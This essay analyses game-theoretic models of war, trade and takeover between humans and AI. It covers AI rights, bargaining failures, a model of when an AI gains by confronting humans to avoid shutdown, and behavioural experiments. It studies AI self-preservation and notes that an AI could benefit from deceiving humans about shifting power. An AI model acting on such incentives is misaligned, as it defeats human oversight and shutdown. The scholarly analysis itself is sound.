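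The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose attacking a side that ignores you yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obedience worthwhile, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that. They would then keep less than 2,999 and would rather ignore the AI. With these payoffs, no set of basic rights can produce a safe equilibrium. Humans also can't easily convince an AI that they won't withdraw its rights later, because they give something up every day to honor them.

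Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine formula. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the contract. If one side breaks it, the court makes that side pay compensation, and both end up with 2. If both break it, each gets 1. Keeping the contract is therefore a dominant strategy for each side.

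Each side gains only 3 from a trade and could gain 5,000 by attacking, but an attack ends the game, while trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which is valuing later rewards less than earlier ones. More rounds can make up for discounting only if the players are extremely patient, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round is worth 99% of the one before, and 3 points per round forever add up to 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. No number of rounds will reach 5,000 unless the discount factor is above 0.9994, so a long future isn't enough by itself. Real trade might require less patience, because its gains could be much larger relative to those of an attack, and an attacker might also have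 to wait for its gains.

Even with enough patience, trade is not the only equilibrium. The game becomes what theorists call a *stag hunt*, in which both sides gain most by cooperating but each would rather attack if it expects an attack. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade to each side. If one side thinks the other will trade with probability q, trading is worth qV to it and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better only if

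q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Number of trades | Value of trade, V | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8% |

A very small doubt about the other side is enough to justify attacking when trade has only just become better than attack, but even a suspicious player should try trade when it is worth far more.

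Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, but argue that standard methods for choosing between equilibria favour cooperation. One such method is risk dominance, which in a symmetric game like this selects the action that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. It selects trade only if V is above 6,000. In the three-round example in their appendix, trade gives each side 12, attacking a peaceful opponent gives 10, mutual attack gives each side 2, and a peaceful victim gets 0. Salib and Goldstein call cooperation the unique risk-dominant equilibrium, but with these payoffs trading and attacking tie, both averaging 6 against an opponent equally likely to do either. Slightly larger gains from trade would make cooperation risk-dominant.

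Salib and Goldstein also note that cooperation becomes harder if the players doubt that their opponent is perfectly rational. This seems especially important when one side reasons much better than the other. An AI might understand that trade is best for everyone and still attack because it doubts that humans understand this. They suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are too weak to be dangerous. Humans would then give up work they could have taken for free, which would be some evidence that they meant to cooperate.

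### "Moderately powerful" AI

Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to moderately powerful AI. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, so it has little to gain from attacking. A high-power system can reliably overpower humanity and may need nothing from us. Moderately powerful systems have roughly human-level capabilities, within a wide margin, and could either win or lose a conflict with humans.

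They expect this middle range to be wide, because trade can remain worthwhile even when one side is better at everything. In their example, a lawyer bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost billing, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

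The restriction is mainly about power rather than reasoning. A near-ideal AI could still be unsure of winning if humans controlled the factories, weapons and data centres. So the model can apply when one side reasons far better than the other, but the payoffs would differ from those in a contest between equals. The better planner would presumably get more than 1,000 in a mutual attack, and might also get more than half the gains from each trade.

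### War as a failure to agree

The second model starts from an old puzzle about why states fight. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to the division that war would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that rational states would both prefer to fighting, so war needs a special explanation. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this argument to humans and AI.

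Two sides, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and a share d is destroyed in the process. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most A can get is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

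p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

(Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's payoff from war.) The two limits differ by d, the share that war would destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

The argument so far requires only that each player compare the value of an offer with the value of fighting, and refuse the offer if it is worse. The model doesn't determine where in the bargaining range they will settle, and a better negotiator could well push the other side close to the worst deal it would accept.

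#### Disagreement about who would win

The range exists only if the two sides have compatible estimates of their chances. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own at b. A demands at least a(1 − d) and B at least b(1 − d). They can't both get what they want if these demands add up to more than 1, which happens when

a + b > 1/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can sum to at most 1.25 if a deal is to be possible. If an AI puts its chance at 50% and humans put theirs at 70%, their demands are 0.40 and 0.56, which total 0.96, so a deal is possible. If the humans put theirs at 80%, their demand rises to 0.64 and the total to 1.04, so there is no deal.

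Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AI. Benchmark scores can't be converted into chances of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and the weapons might be unfamiliar. AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Either side may bluff, and bluffs are more likely to work when true strength is hard to measure.

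He also thinks humans are likely to be overconfident. People who have only known AI as an obedient tool may not seriously consider that it could fight, and may in effect put their own chance of winning at 100%. With d = 0.2, this rules out a deal with any AI that puts its own chance above 25%. More generally, if the AI's estimate is right, humans can overestimate their chances by up to d/(1 − d) before a deal becomes impossible. That margin is 25 percentage points here, and it grows as the expected destruction from war increases.

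Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, which he treats as a worst case. The overconfident humans in his model are rational only in a limited sense. They choose correctly given their estimate, but the estimate is bad, and they don't correct it when the AI refuses their offers.

Fully rational players might correct their overconfidence. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, studied situations in which war is wasteful and happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement. They argue that if both sides are willing to fight, each should conclude that it has overestimated its own strength or underestimated its opponent's. At least one side will then prefer to settle, so mutual optimism can't cause a war. Goldstein cites this paper to support the claim that overconfidence leads to war, although its main result counts against that claim.

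Critics reply that one side can often start a war alone. A rational side may also knowingly risk war by making a tough demand. These objections seem strong for AI, since an AI could attack without human agreement. Still, inferring a war's likely outcome from the other side's willingness to fight could be valuable. If an AI is much better than humans at predicting that outcome, its willingness to fight is stronger evidence than a human rival's, unless it is bluffing. Humans who regard the AI as a tool would probably ignore this evidence.

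#### Growing power

Two sides that agree on everything may still fight if one is becoming stronger. Suppose humans and an AI have to divide one pot now and an equal pot later. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance of winning one later. A war now would destroy 20% of each pot and give the winner the rest.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot and 0.28 of the second, because by then the AI could expect 0.72 from fighting. That totals 1.28, so they attack. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 1.6 in total and the AI 0.4, since the AI expects only 0.16 from a war now. But the AI would have to accept 0.4 later, when it could get 0.72 by fighting, and humans have no reason to believe it would.

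International relations scholars call the resulting attack a preventive war. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. He expects large power shifts with AI, because capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump suddenly, and may grow even faster once AI systems improve each other. Some of the agreements humans would most like to make would also shift power. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch is in a weaker position in every later negotiation.

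In this example, humans attack because they reason well enough to foresee the shift. Humans who didn't foresee it would accept a generous share of the first pot, stay at peace, and discover later that they had little to bargain with.

#### No obvious place to stop

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war spreads. He gives this table for two sides that are already fighting:

| | Total war | Limited war |
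|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is another stag hunt. A side is better off limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that people solve such problems with *focal points*, options that stand out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to choose them. People asked to pick the same positive number as a stranger tend to choose 1. In war, shorelines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons have served as focal points.

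Goldstein points out that many of these limits depend on similarities between the two sides. Each army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems territory or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

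Better reasoning doesn't solve the problem of coordinating on a focal point, because the payoffs alone don't identify one. An AI trained on human writing might know our conventions very well, perhaps better than most generals do. But it would have no civilians of its own, so if it followed the rule about sparing civilians, its opponents couldn't reciprocate in kind.

### When confrontation pays

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) mostly models a single decision-maker, an AI that receives a reward r at each time step while it runs and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Humans shut it down with a fixed probability s at each step. To avoid this risk, the AI can confront them. It then takes a one-time penalty C, receives no reward for that step, and runs forever with no risk of shutdown.

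If the AI stays under human control, the probability that it is still running after t steps is (1 − s)^t. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

r + γ(1 − s)r + γ²(1 − s)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

If it confronts the humans at once, it gets

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

The AI's *confrontation incentive* is the second value minus the first. When it is positive, an AI that cares only about its reward will choose confrontation.

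With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, staying is worth r/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25 steps of reward. Confronting is worth 99 steps of reward minus whatever the AI loses in the confrontation, so the AI does better by confronting if it loses less than about 48.75 steps of reward. This threshold is much lower for a less patient AI. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk it is about 3.74 steps, and with γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk it is below zero, so the AI wouldn't confront even if it lost nothing by doing so.

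Saklakov also states that almost any misaligned AI would eventually try to take control, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents in many environments tend to avoid shutdown. His own formula contradicts this as a general rule, because a misaligned AI whose confrontation cost is above the threshold would accept the risk of shutdown instead.

The model fits asymmetric boundedness better than the symmetrical games do, because the AI calculates perfectly while the humans appear only as a fixed risk of shutdown. But two simplifications make confrontation look more attractive than it may be. One is that an attempted takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability w, that failure means shutdown, and that the AI loses C steps of reward by trying. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, the AI does better by confronting only when 99w −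 C is more than 50.25. It would then need a 51% chance of success even if C were zero, and a 71% chance if C were 20.

The other simplification is that humans don't adjust the risk of shutdown. If they could credibly reduce it from 1% to 0.1% per step, staying would be worth about 91 steps and the threshold would fall from 48.75 to about 8. Reassuring the AI this way could prevent a confrontation, but humans would give up much of the control that the shutdown was supposed to provide.

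#### Humans who can strike first

Saklakov then turns the humans into a player. They can trust the AI or pre-empt it by shutting it down, while the AI can cooperate or fight. Here the humans' payoff comes first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | high, high | very low, value of takeover |
| **Humans pre-empt** | moderate, 0 | low, low |

Under his theorem, a peaceful equilibrium can exist if the confrontation incentive is negative, but not if it is zero or positive. He assumes that both sides are rational and that their incentives are common knowledge.

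The argument for conflict is that if the AI gains from confrontation, it will fight humans who trust it, so humans who realise this will pre-empt. Saklakov calls pre-emption the humans' dominant strategy in this case, but his table doesn't support that, because humans do better to trust the AI if it cooperates. Pre-emption is best only if humans expect the AI to fight, so they have to predict its choice.

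Saklakov's treatment of the case where the incentive is exactly zero is also doubtful. The AI then gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, so trust and cooperation are still a Nash equilibrium. Saklakov excludes this case because humans couldn't rely on an indifferent AI. That worry is sensible, but it is an additional assumption.

The theorem's prediction that conflict is certain also depends on the payoff the AI gets from fighting humans who are already shutting it down, which the table gives only as "low". If this is worse than the 0 it gets from a quiet shutdown, the AI would fight humans who trusted it but give in to humans who pre-empted. Humans would pre-empt an AI that fought but trust one that cooperated. One side would then want to change its choice in every cell, as in the software licence game, and the only equilibrium would involve randomising.

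A more serious difficulty is that humans may be unable to verify that an advanced AI has no reason to confront them. Saklakov himself draws this conclusion from computer science results showing that finding the best plan in a complex, partly hidden environment can be infeasible. Without that verification, the two sides lack the common knowledge in his theorem. He accepts that humans who merely suspect an AI may strike first, even if it has no wish to fight.

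### How much rationality each conclusion needs

In Salib and Goldstein's state of nature, attacking is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. The same is true of keeping an enforceable contract when attack is not an option, and of humans exploiting an AI that has only basic rights. A player that knows its own payoffs can therefore choose correctly in these cases even if it cannot predict its opponent.

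More of the conclusions depend on correct beliefs. An AI with basic rights obeys only if it correctly expects humans to exploit it. The AI in Saklakov's first model has to estimate the risk of shutdown, the cost of a takeover and, in any realistic version, its chance of success. A declining power will start a preventive war only if it expects the shift in power. Fearon's bargaining range can exist even when both sides' estimates are wrong, as long as they are compatible. If the true odds are even, but humans put their chance of winning at 30% and the AI puts its own at 70%, they can still make peace, though humans would be willing to accept a worse deal than they need to.

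Common knowledge matters most where players reason about each other's reasoning. In the three-round trade example, each side has to expect in the first round that the other will expect cooperation in the third. Fey and Ramsay's result also depends on shared knowledge, since each side learns from the other's willingness to fight and knows that the other is doing the same. Saklakov assumes common knowledge for his whole theorem, but the argument for conflict only requires that humans know the AI's incentive and expect the AI to act on it.

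In the stag hunts, even common knowledge that both sides are perfectly rational does not guarantee peace. They can still both attack, because each correctly expects the other to attack. To avoid this, each side needs a reason to expect the other to hold back, just as Ann and Bob each need a reason to expect the other to choose the same café.

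## When equilibrium predictions mislead

Many of the conclusions in these models hold only if each side is right about what the other will do. That may make them a poor guide when one side reasons far better than the other. The argument has four premises:

1. An equilibrium reliably predicts behaviour only if each side's beliefs about the other are right.
2. People don't work out equilibrium strategies in large games, and often don't play them in small ones.
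3. A much better reasoner can learn what people really do.
4. It will then choose its best response to that behaviour, and not to the behaviour of an ideal opponent.

If all four are true, the better reasoner plays a best response to people, but people don't play a best response to it, so the outcome need not be an equilibrium of the original game. The argument seems mostly right, but it changes the prediction a lot in some games and hardly at all in others.

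### What the players have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out how much players have to know for equilibrium to follow. In the simplest case, players are in equilibrium if each is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Nobody has to know that anyone else is rational.

Players usually have only probabilities for what the others will do, and Aumann and Brandenburger call these conjectures. In a two-player game, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. In the licence game, the vendor would have to know that the consumer expects an inspection with probability 0.1, and the consumer would have to know that the vendor expects her to cheat with probability 0.2.

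With three or more players, the conjectures have to be common knowledge. The players also need a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing much. But Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that the results fail if any condition is dropped.

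People can sometimes know what someone else expects of them. A car buyer, for example, might know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and know what those statistics are. An AI could plausibly be in the salesman's position, with a huge record of how people negotiate, but it is much harder to imagine people knowing what the AI had concluded from it.

Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, used the two-player theorem to study why people depart from equilibrium. If two people aren't in equilibrium, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, and an experimenter can look for it by asking what they want, what they expect the other to do, and what they think the other expects. Healy cites an experiment by Kneeland in which 93% of people chose a dominant strategy when they had one. Only 71% also behaved as if they believed others were rational, and the share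 fell further with each extra layer of belief.

### A guard and two doors

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night, and an intruder tries one of them. The intruder gets in whenever they choose different doors. If the guard watches the left door with probability g and the intruder tries it with probability i, the chance of a break-in is

g(1 − i) + (1 − g)i.

A guard who watches the left door 60% of the time and the right door 40% will lose 60% of the time to an intruder who always tries the right door. In equilibrium, both would choose a door at random with equal probability and the intruder would get in half the time, so the equilibrium prediction is off by ten percentage points. An intruder who followed the equilibrium strategy against this guard would still get in only half the time.

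When g = ½, the formula gives ½ for every value of i. If the guard chooses by tossing a fair coin out of the intruder's sight, no intruder can outwit the guard, however intelligent.

The intruder also has to discover the habit. If it watches for ten nights and then tries the door that the guard watched less often (tossing a coin if there is a tie), it will pick the right door about 73% of the time and have about a 55% chance of getting in. After a hundred nights, it will pick the right door about 98% of the time and have almost a 60% chance of getting in. A better reasoner can't learn much from ten nights of evidence if the guard's choices are otherwise random, though knowing how other guards behave would help.

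### The centipede game

In the guarding game, the guard's mistakes only help the intruder. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested a game in which both players can gain by departing from equilibrium. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger part of a growing pile of money, which ends the game, or to pass. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), a Caltech magazine's account of the research, calls the players Rita and Bruce and gives these payoffs:

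| When the game ends | Rita gets | Bruce gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rita takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bruce takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Rita takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bruce takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4, Bruce does better by taking $3.20 than by passing and getting $1.60. Rita can foresee this, so on turn 3 she should take $1.60 instead of getting $0.80. Bruce can foresee that too, so he should take on turn 2, and Rita should therefore take her $0.40 on turn 1. Reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction. If it's common knowledge that both players are rational and care only about their own money, the game ends at once. The same reasoning applies to the original version, whose hundred moves gave the game its name.

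It takes only a little doubt to change this. On turn 3, Rita gets $1.60 by taking. If she passes, she gets $6.40 if Bruce also passes and $0.80 if he doesn't. Passing is better if the probability p that Bruce will pass satisfies

6.40p + 0.80(1 − p) > 1.60,

or p > 1/7. The same threshold applies on earlier turns if the player expects to take at the next opportunity, because the payoffs keep the same proportions.

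According to *Engineering & Science*, only one of the 138 people in the experiment took the money at every opportunity, and nine always passed. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that the first player took the money immediately in 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of games with higher stakes. Each person played nine or ten games against different opponents, so these were not first-time errors by people who had misread the rules, although people did take the money sooner in later games.

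What would an ideal player do against them? *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) gives the results of 29 six-move games. None ended on turn 1. Three ended on turn 2, three on turn 3, nine on turn 4, ten on turn 5 and three on turn 6, and in one game nobody took. From these figures one can estimate how often the second player takes at each opportunity, and so what each plan would earn the first player on average:

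| First player's plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Take on turn 1 | $0.40 |
| Take on turn 3 | $1.46 |
| Take on turn 5 | $3.79 |
| Never take | $5.10 |

The last figure depends on only four games that reached turn 6, so it could easily be wrong. But passing on the first two opportunities clearly pays. An ideal player who knew how people play would pass and earn more than nine times the equilibrium payoff. The human opponent would usually benefit too. If the ideal player takes on turn 5, the opponent gets $1.60, compared with 10 cents in equilibrium.

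#### Bad reasoning or different preferences?

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by assuming that a few players were altruists. Even a selfish player should then pass at first, either to benefit from an altruist or to be mistaken for one. They later tested versions in which the total stayed the same and passing only made the division less equal. Altruists had no reason to pass in these versions. The games ended early, but over half still went beyond the first move. This led them to a model in which people make mistakes and expect others to make them.

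Healy's more recent experiment supports altruism as an explanation in at least one kind of game. He asked people how much they valued each possible division of the money. In one version, passing risked $1 for a possible gain of $5. In about 44% of the situations examined in that version, the player preferred to pass whatever the opponent would do next. Selfish players passed too, because they correctly expected many opponents to pass. In the final round, nobody took the money on any of the first three turns.

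The people in that version may have reasoned quite well. An analyst who assumed that everyone wanted only money would have predicted the wrong outcome by solving the wrong game. Better information about what people want would correct the prediction, while a theory of their mistakes might add little.

Healy also tried a version in which whoever took the money got nearly all of it. The first player got $15 for taking immediately, or $1 if they passed and the opponent then took. In the final round, 68% of first players took immediately, and no game went beyond the third turn. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) found a similar contrast. Games ended on average between turns 4.6 and 5.4 when the total payoff grew, and between turns 1.2 and 1.9 when it stayed constant.

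Backward induction predicts behaviour fairly well when waiting is dangerous and the loser gets almost nothing. An AI takeover would probably be more like that than like a game in which the pot grows for both players, so the original experiment may exaggerate how badly equilibrium would predict behaviour in a takeover.

### Objections

The argument is weak where a player has a dominant strategy, as the AI does in Salib and Goldstein's state of nature. The humans' behaviour is harder to predict. Healy found that about half of the cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma acted rationally, given their preferences and beliefs. Many others cooperated even though they said they would prefer the result of defecting whatever the other person did. A government might likewise hold back when its payoffs favoured attack, but the AI in Salib and Goldstein's game would still attack it.

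#### Protection that has to be computed

In two-player zero-sum games, the weaker side can rely on its equilibrium strategy, as the coin-tossing guard does, but only if it can find that strategy. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, studied this at two chess tournaments with a game called Race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If they may add any number from 1 to 9, the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. If they may add any number from 1 to 10, the first player can always win by starting with 1 and then reaching 12, 23, 34 and every eleventh number after that.

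The two versions of the game require the same kind of reasoning, but chess players found the winning sequence at the first key number in 57.3% of games in the easier version and only 12.6% in the harder one. In nearly two-thirds of the harder games, neither player got onto the sequence and stayed on it until the total reached at least 78. An opponent who knew the solution would have beaten most of these players, even when they could have guaranteed themselves a win.

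The guarding game also becomes harder if one room is worth more than the other. Suppose the guard loses 3 when the intruder breaks in through the left door and 1 when the intruder breaks in through the right. A guard who watches the left door three-quarters of the time loses 0.75 on average, whichever door the intruder tries. A guard who still tosses a fair coin loses 1.5 on average to an intruder who always goes left. With many doors and several guards, finding the best probabilities may require a computer.

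Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not protect even a player who calculates it perfectly. In the licence game, a consumer who faces the equilibrium inspection rate of 10% loses nothing by always cheating. If she does, the vendor's expected payoff falls from −2 in equilibrium to 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−6) = −9.6. Conflict between humans and AI is rarely zero-sum, because both sides usually have something to lose from a fight.

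#### Institutions and AI advisers

Governments and companies can hire specialists, use random number generators and ask AI systems for advice, so they needn't rely on one person's reasoning. This seems to be one of the strongest objections, because a strategy can be hard to find but easy to follow. Someone who learned the numbers 1, 12, 23 and so on could win the harder Race to 100 every time they moved first. They could also check the advice themselves by working backwards from 100.

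Some good advice is hard to check. If an adviser tells a government to accept a deal or delay a shutdown, the government may have to trust the adviser's predictions about the other AI. The adviser might also be misaligned, or recommend an equilibrium strategy that does badly against the other AI's actual behaviour. Institutions are also vulnerable because a better reasoner can study the rules and published procedures that make them more consistent than individuals.

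#### Can anyone predict what people will do?

There has never been a war between humans and AI, so an AI would have no direct evidence of how people would behave in one. Experiments with chess players suggest that even behavior in a simple game can be hard to predict. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reported that 69% of chess players ended a centipede game on the first move, including every grandmaster who had the chance. Levitt and colleagues closely followed its design and found that only 3.9% did so, including none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first. An AI that used the results of either experiment to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

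Knowing that a player reasoned well would not have been enough to predict their play in Levitt and colleagues' centipede game, where the equilibrium is to stop on the first move. Fifteen players never missed a winning move in Race to 100, a test of backward induction. Between them, they had ten chances to stop the centipede game on its first move, and they never did. Given how the others played, passing was more profitable on every turn except the last. First players who passed on turn 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping immediately.

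Healy found that people who made one kind of irrational choice in one game were no more likely to make another kind in a different game. This counts against the premise that a good reasoner can learn what people do and apply it in a new setting. Far more data might help the AI, but it might also make the AI too confident that people will keep habits that a crisis would change.

An AI that recognised how little it knew would be more cautious, and might choose a plan that did reasonably well against many kinds of human behaviour. Similarly, an intruder with only ten nights of evidence might hesitate to risk everything on one door. Equilibrium still wouldn't be a good prediction, because people could be wrong about the AI even if the AI was right to be unsure about them.

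#### An AI that uses rules of thumb

Advanced AI, like people, may not calculate best responses. It may reason mostly by recognising patterns and applying rules that worked before. For example, GPT-5.4 habitually opened with an offer of 40. An analyst who assumed that it would exploit people's real behaviour like an ideal player would have been wrong.

For current systems, this weakens the last premise more than it weakens the case against equilibrium, because there is even less reason to expect an equilibrium if neither side reliably chooses a best response. An AI could also exploit people without explicit calculation, if training had rewarded whatever worked against them. How close it came to ideal play would then depend on how much the new conflict resembled its training.

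### Is rational play the worst case?

Goldstein calls his analysis a "worst-case scenario" because he argues that war may occur even if humans and AI both play optimally. He seems to mean that rational players are the hardest case for showing that war is possible, and that real players would be more likely to fight. The claim about real players would follow only if mistakes never prevented a war. The phrase could also mean that rational players are the most dangerous, but this would require mistakes never to cause a war.

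Some mistakes make war more likely, including the overconfidence about winning that Goldstein expects of humans. He also worries that AI systems could make decisions so quickly that people would have to rush their responses and would make more errors. He is also concerned that leaders might start a war to make AI a scapegoat for economic problems. Such a war might benefit the leaders but be a terrible choice for their country, so a model that treats "humanity" as one rational player would leave it out.

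Healy's experiments show another way negotiations can fail. In one game, both players did best by coordinating, but each preferred a different way to do it. Many people insisted on their own preferred option even when nearly certain that the other player would do the same. Second players who could see the first player's choice before moving almost always went along with it. A dispute may therefore be more dangerous when both sides act at once than when one side can see what the other has done and respond.

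Other mistakes make peace more likely. Trade between humans and AI can be a stag hunt, in which even two perfectly rational players may attack each other. If people tend to hold back even when attacking would benefit them, an AI that knows this has more reason to expect peace, and trade may become its best choice.

The same kind of mistake can also work in either direction. In the earlier example of growing power, humans attack at once because they foresee their chance of winning falling from 90% to 10%. Suppose they wrongly believe that their later chance will be h. Since war destroys a fifth of each pot, they then expect to be able to get as much as

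1 + (1 − 0.8(1 − h)) = 1.2 + 0.8h

from keeping the peace, against 1.44 from attacking now. If h is above 30%, they don't attack. Overconfidence about winning a war today can cause one, whereas overconfidence about winning a war tomorrow can prevent one today.

But the peace may not last. Once the AI is stronger, it will demand at least 0.72 of the second pot. Humans who still overestimate their chance of winning will demand 0.8h, where h is their estimate, so a deal is possible only if h is at most 35%. If their estimate is 40%, they will fight with a 10% chance of winning after refusing to attack when they had a 90% chance. An AI that understood this would have good reason to let them keep believing that the balance of power was hardly changing.

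## Players with limited computation: when the weaker side loses and when it gains

The humans in that example lose because they misjudge the future. A player that understands its situation perfectly can still have too little memory or computing time to carry out a good strategy. Game theorists have studied this kind of limit since the 1980s. Some of their results describe an extreme form of asymmetric boundedness, in which one player is a very simple machine and the other has no limits. The machine often loses, but in some games it does better by being simple than it would by reasoning well.

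### A player with a fixed number of states

Most of this work models the weaker player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action. The machine updates its state after every round, based only on its current state and the opponent's last action.

Tit-for-tat is a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the round before, so it answers a defection (a betrayal) with a defection. It needs two states:

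| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, measures the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out. A machine that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives it needs four states. Some strategies are easy to describe, but no finite machine can carry them out. Rubinstein (1998), in *Complexity Considerations*, gives the example of a player who forever alternates single rounds of cooperation with runs of defection, where the first run lasts one round and each later run is one round longer than the last.

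A machine with only two states, such as tit-for-tat, can do well against an ideal player. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Over a very long game against tit-for-tat, an ideal player would average 3 by always cooperating, 2 by alternating between the two actions, and about 1 by always defecting. The ideal player therefore cooperates, and the machine also averages 3.

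Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of carrying out a strategy from the difficulty of choosing one, and his model limits only the first. A brilliant strategist may therefore have designed the two-state machine after studying every alternative.

### Losing every round

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied repeated games between an automaton and an opponent that can use any strategy, however complicated. They proved that in zero-sum games the opponent can drive the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level.

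In matching pennies, this means the weaker player loses every round. These automata can't randomize during the game, so the most one can guarantee itself is −1 a round.

The opponent doesn't have to know the machine in advance. It can list all possible machines and play the perfect reply to the first one until it loses a round, which proves that guess wrong. It then moves to the next machine on the list that fits everything it has seen. Only finitely many machines come before the right one, so it eventually stops losing. This may take a very long time, but a finite number of early losses doesn't change the long-run average.

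### Blackmail in a game of chicken

Gilboa and Samet's other main result explains their subtitle, *The Tyranny of the Weak*. Against a large class of automata, the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, which amounts to learning how the machine behaves and then playing the best response. This makes the stronger player predictable, and in some games the automaton's owner can use that to "blackmail" them.

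The game of chicken is a simple example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve first. The machine's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Machine dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the machine has a single state and always dares. Its unrestricted opponent can dare too and get 0 in every round, or swerve and get 1. The opponent does best to swerve, so the machine gets 4, the highest payoff in the table. Here the unrestricted player ends up at its security level, as the machine does in matching pennies.

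If the machine's owner could adapt, the opponent might dare for a while to push the owner to swerve, and the two might settle on both swerving, for a payoff of 3 each. But the one-state machine always makes the same move, so daring against it would only lower the opponent's own payoff.

This works only if the machine is extremely stubborn. Suppose it gives in permanently after k crashes. The opponent can then accept 0 for k rounds and get 4 in every round after that, instead of getting 1 in every round. If the opponent values each round at 99% of the one before, waiting is better whenever 4 × 0.99ᵏ is more than 1, so the machine has to hold out through at least 138 crashes. Against an opponent that cares only about the long-run average, no finite number is enough.

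#### Machines that never forgive

The dominant strategy exists only against *connected* machines, in which some sequence of the opponent's moves leads from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this condition rules out "vengeful" machines, which punish the opponent forever for one early move.

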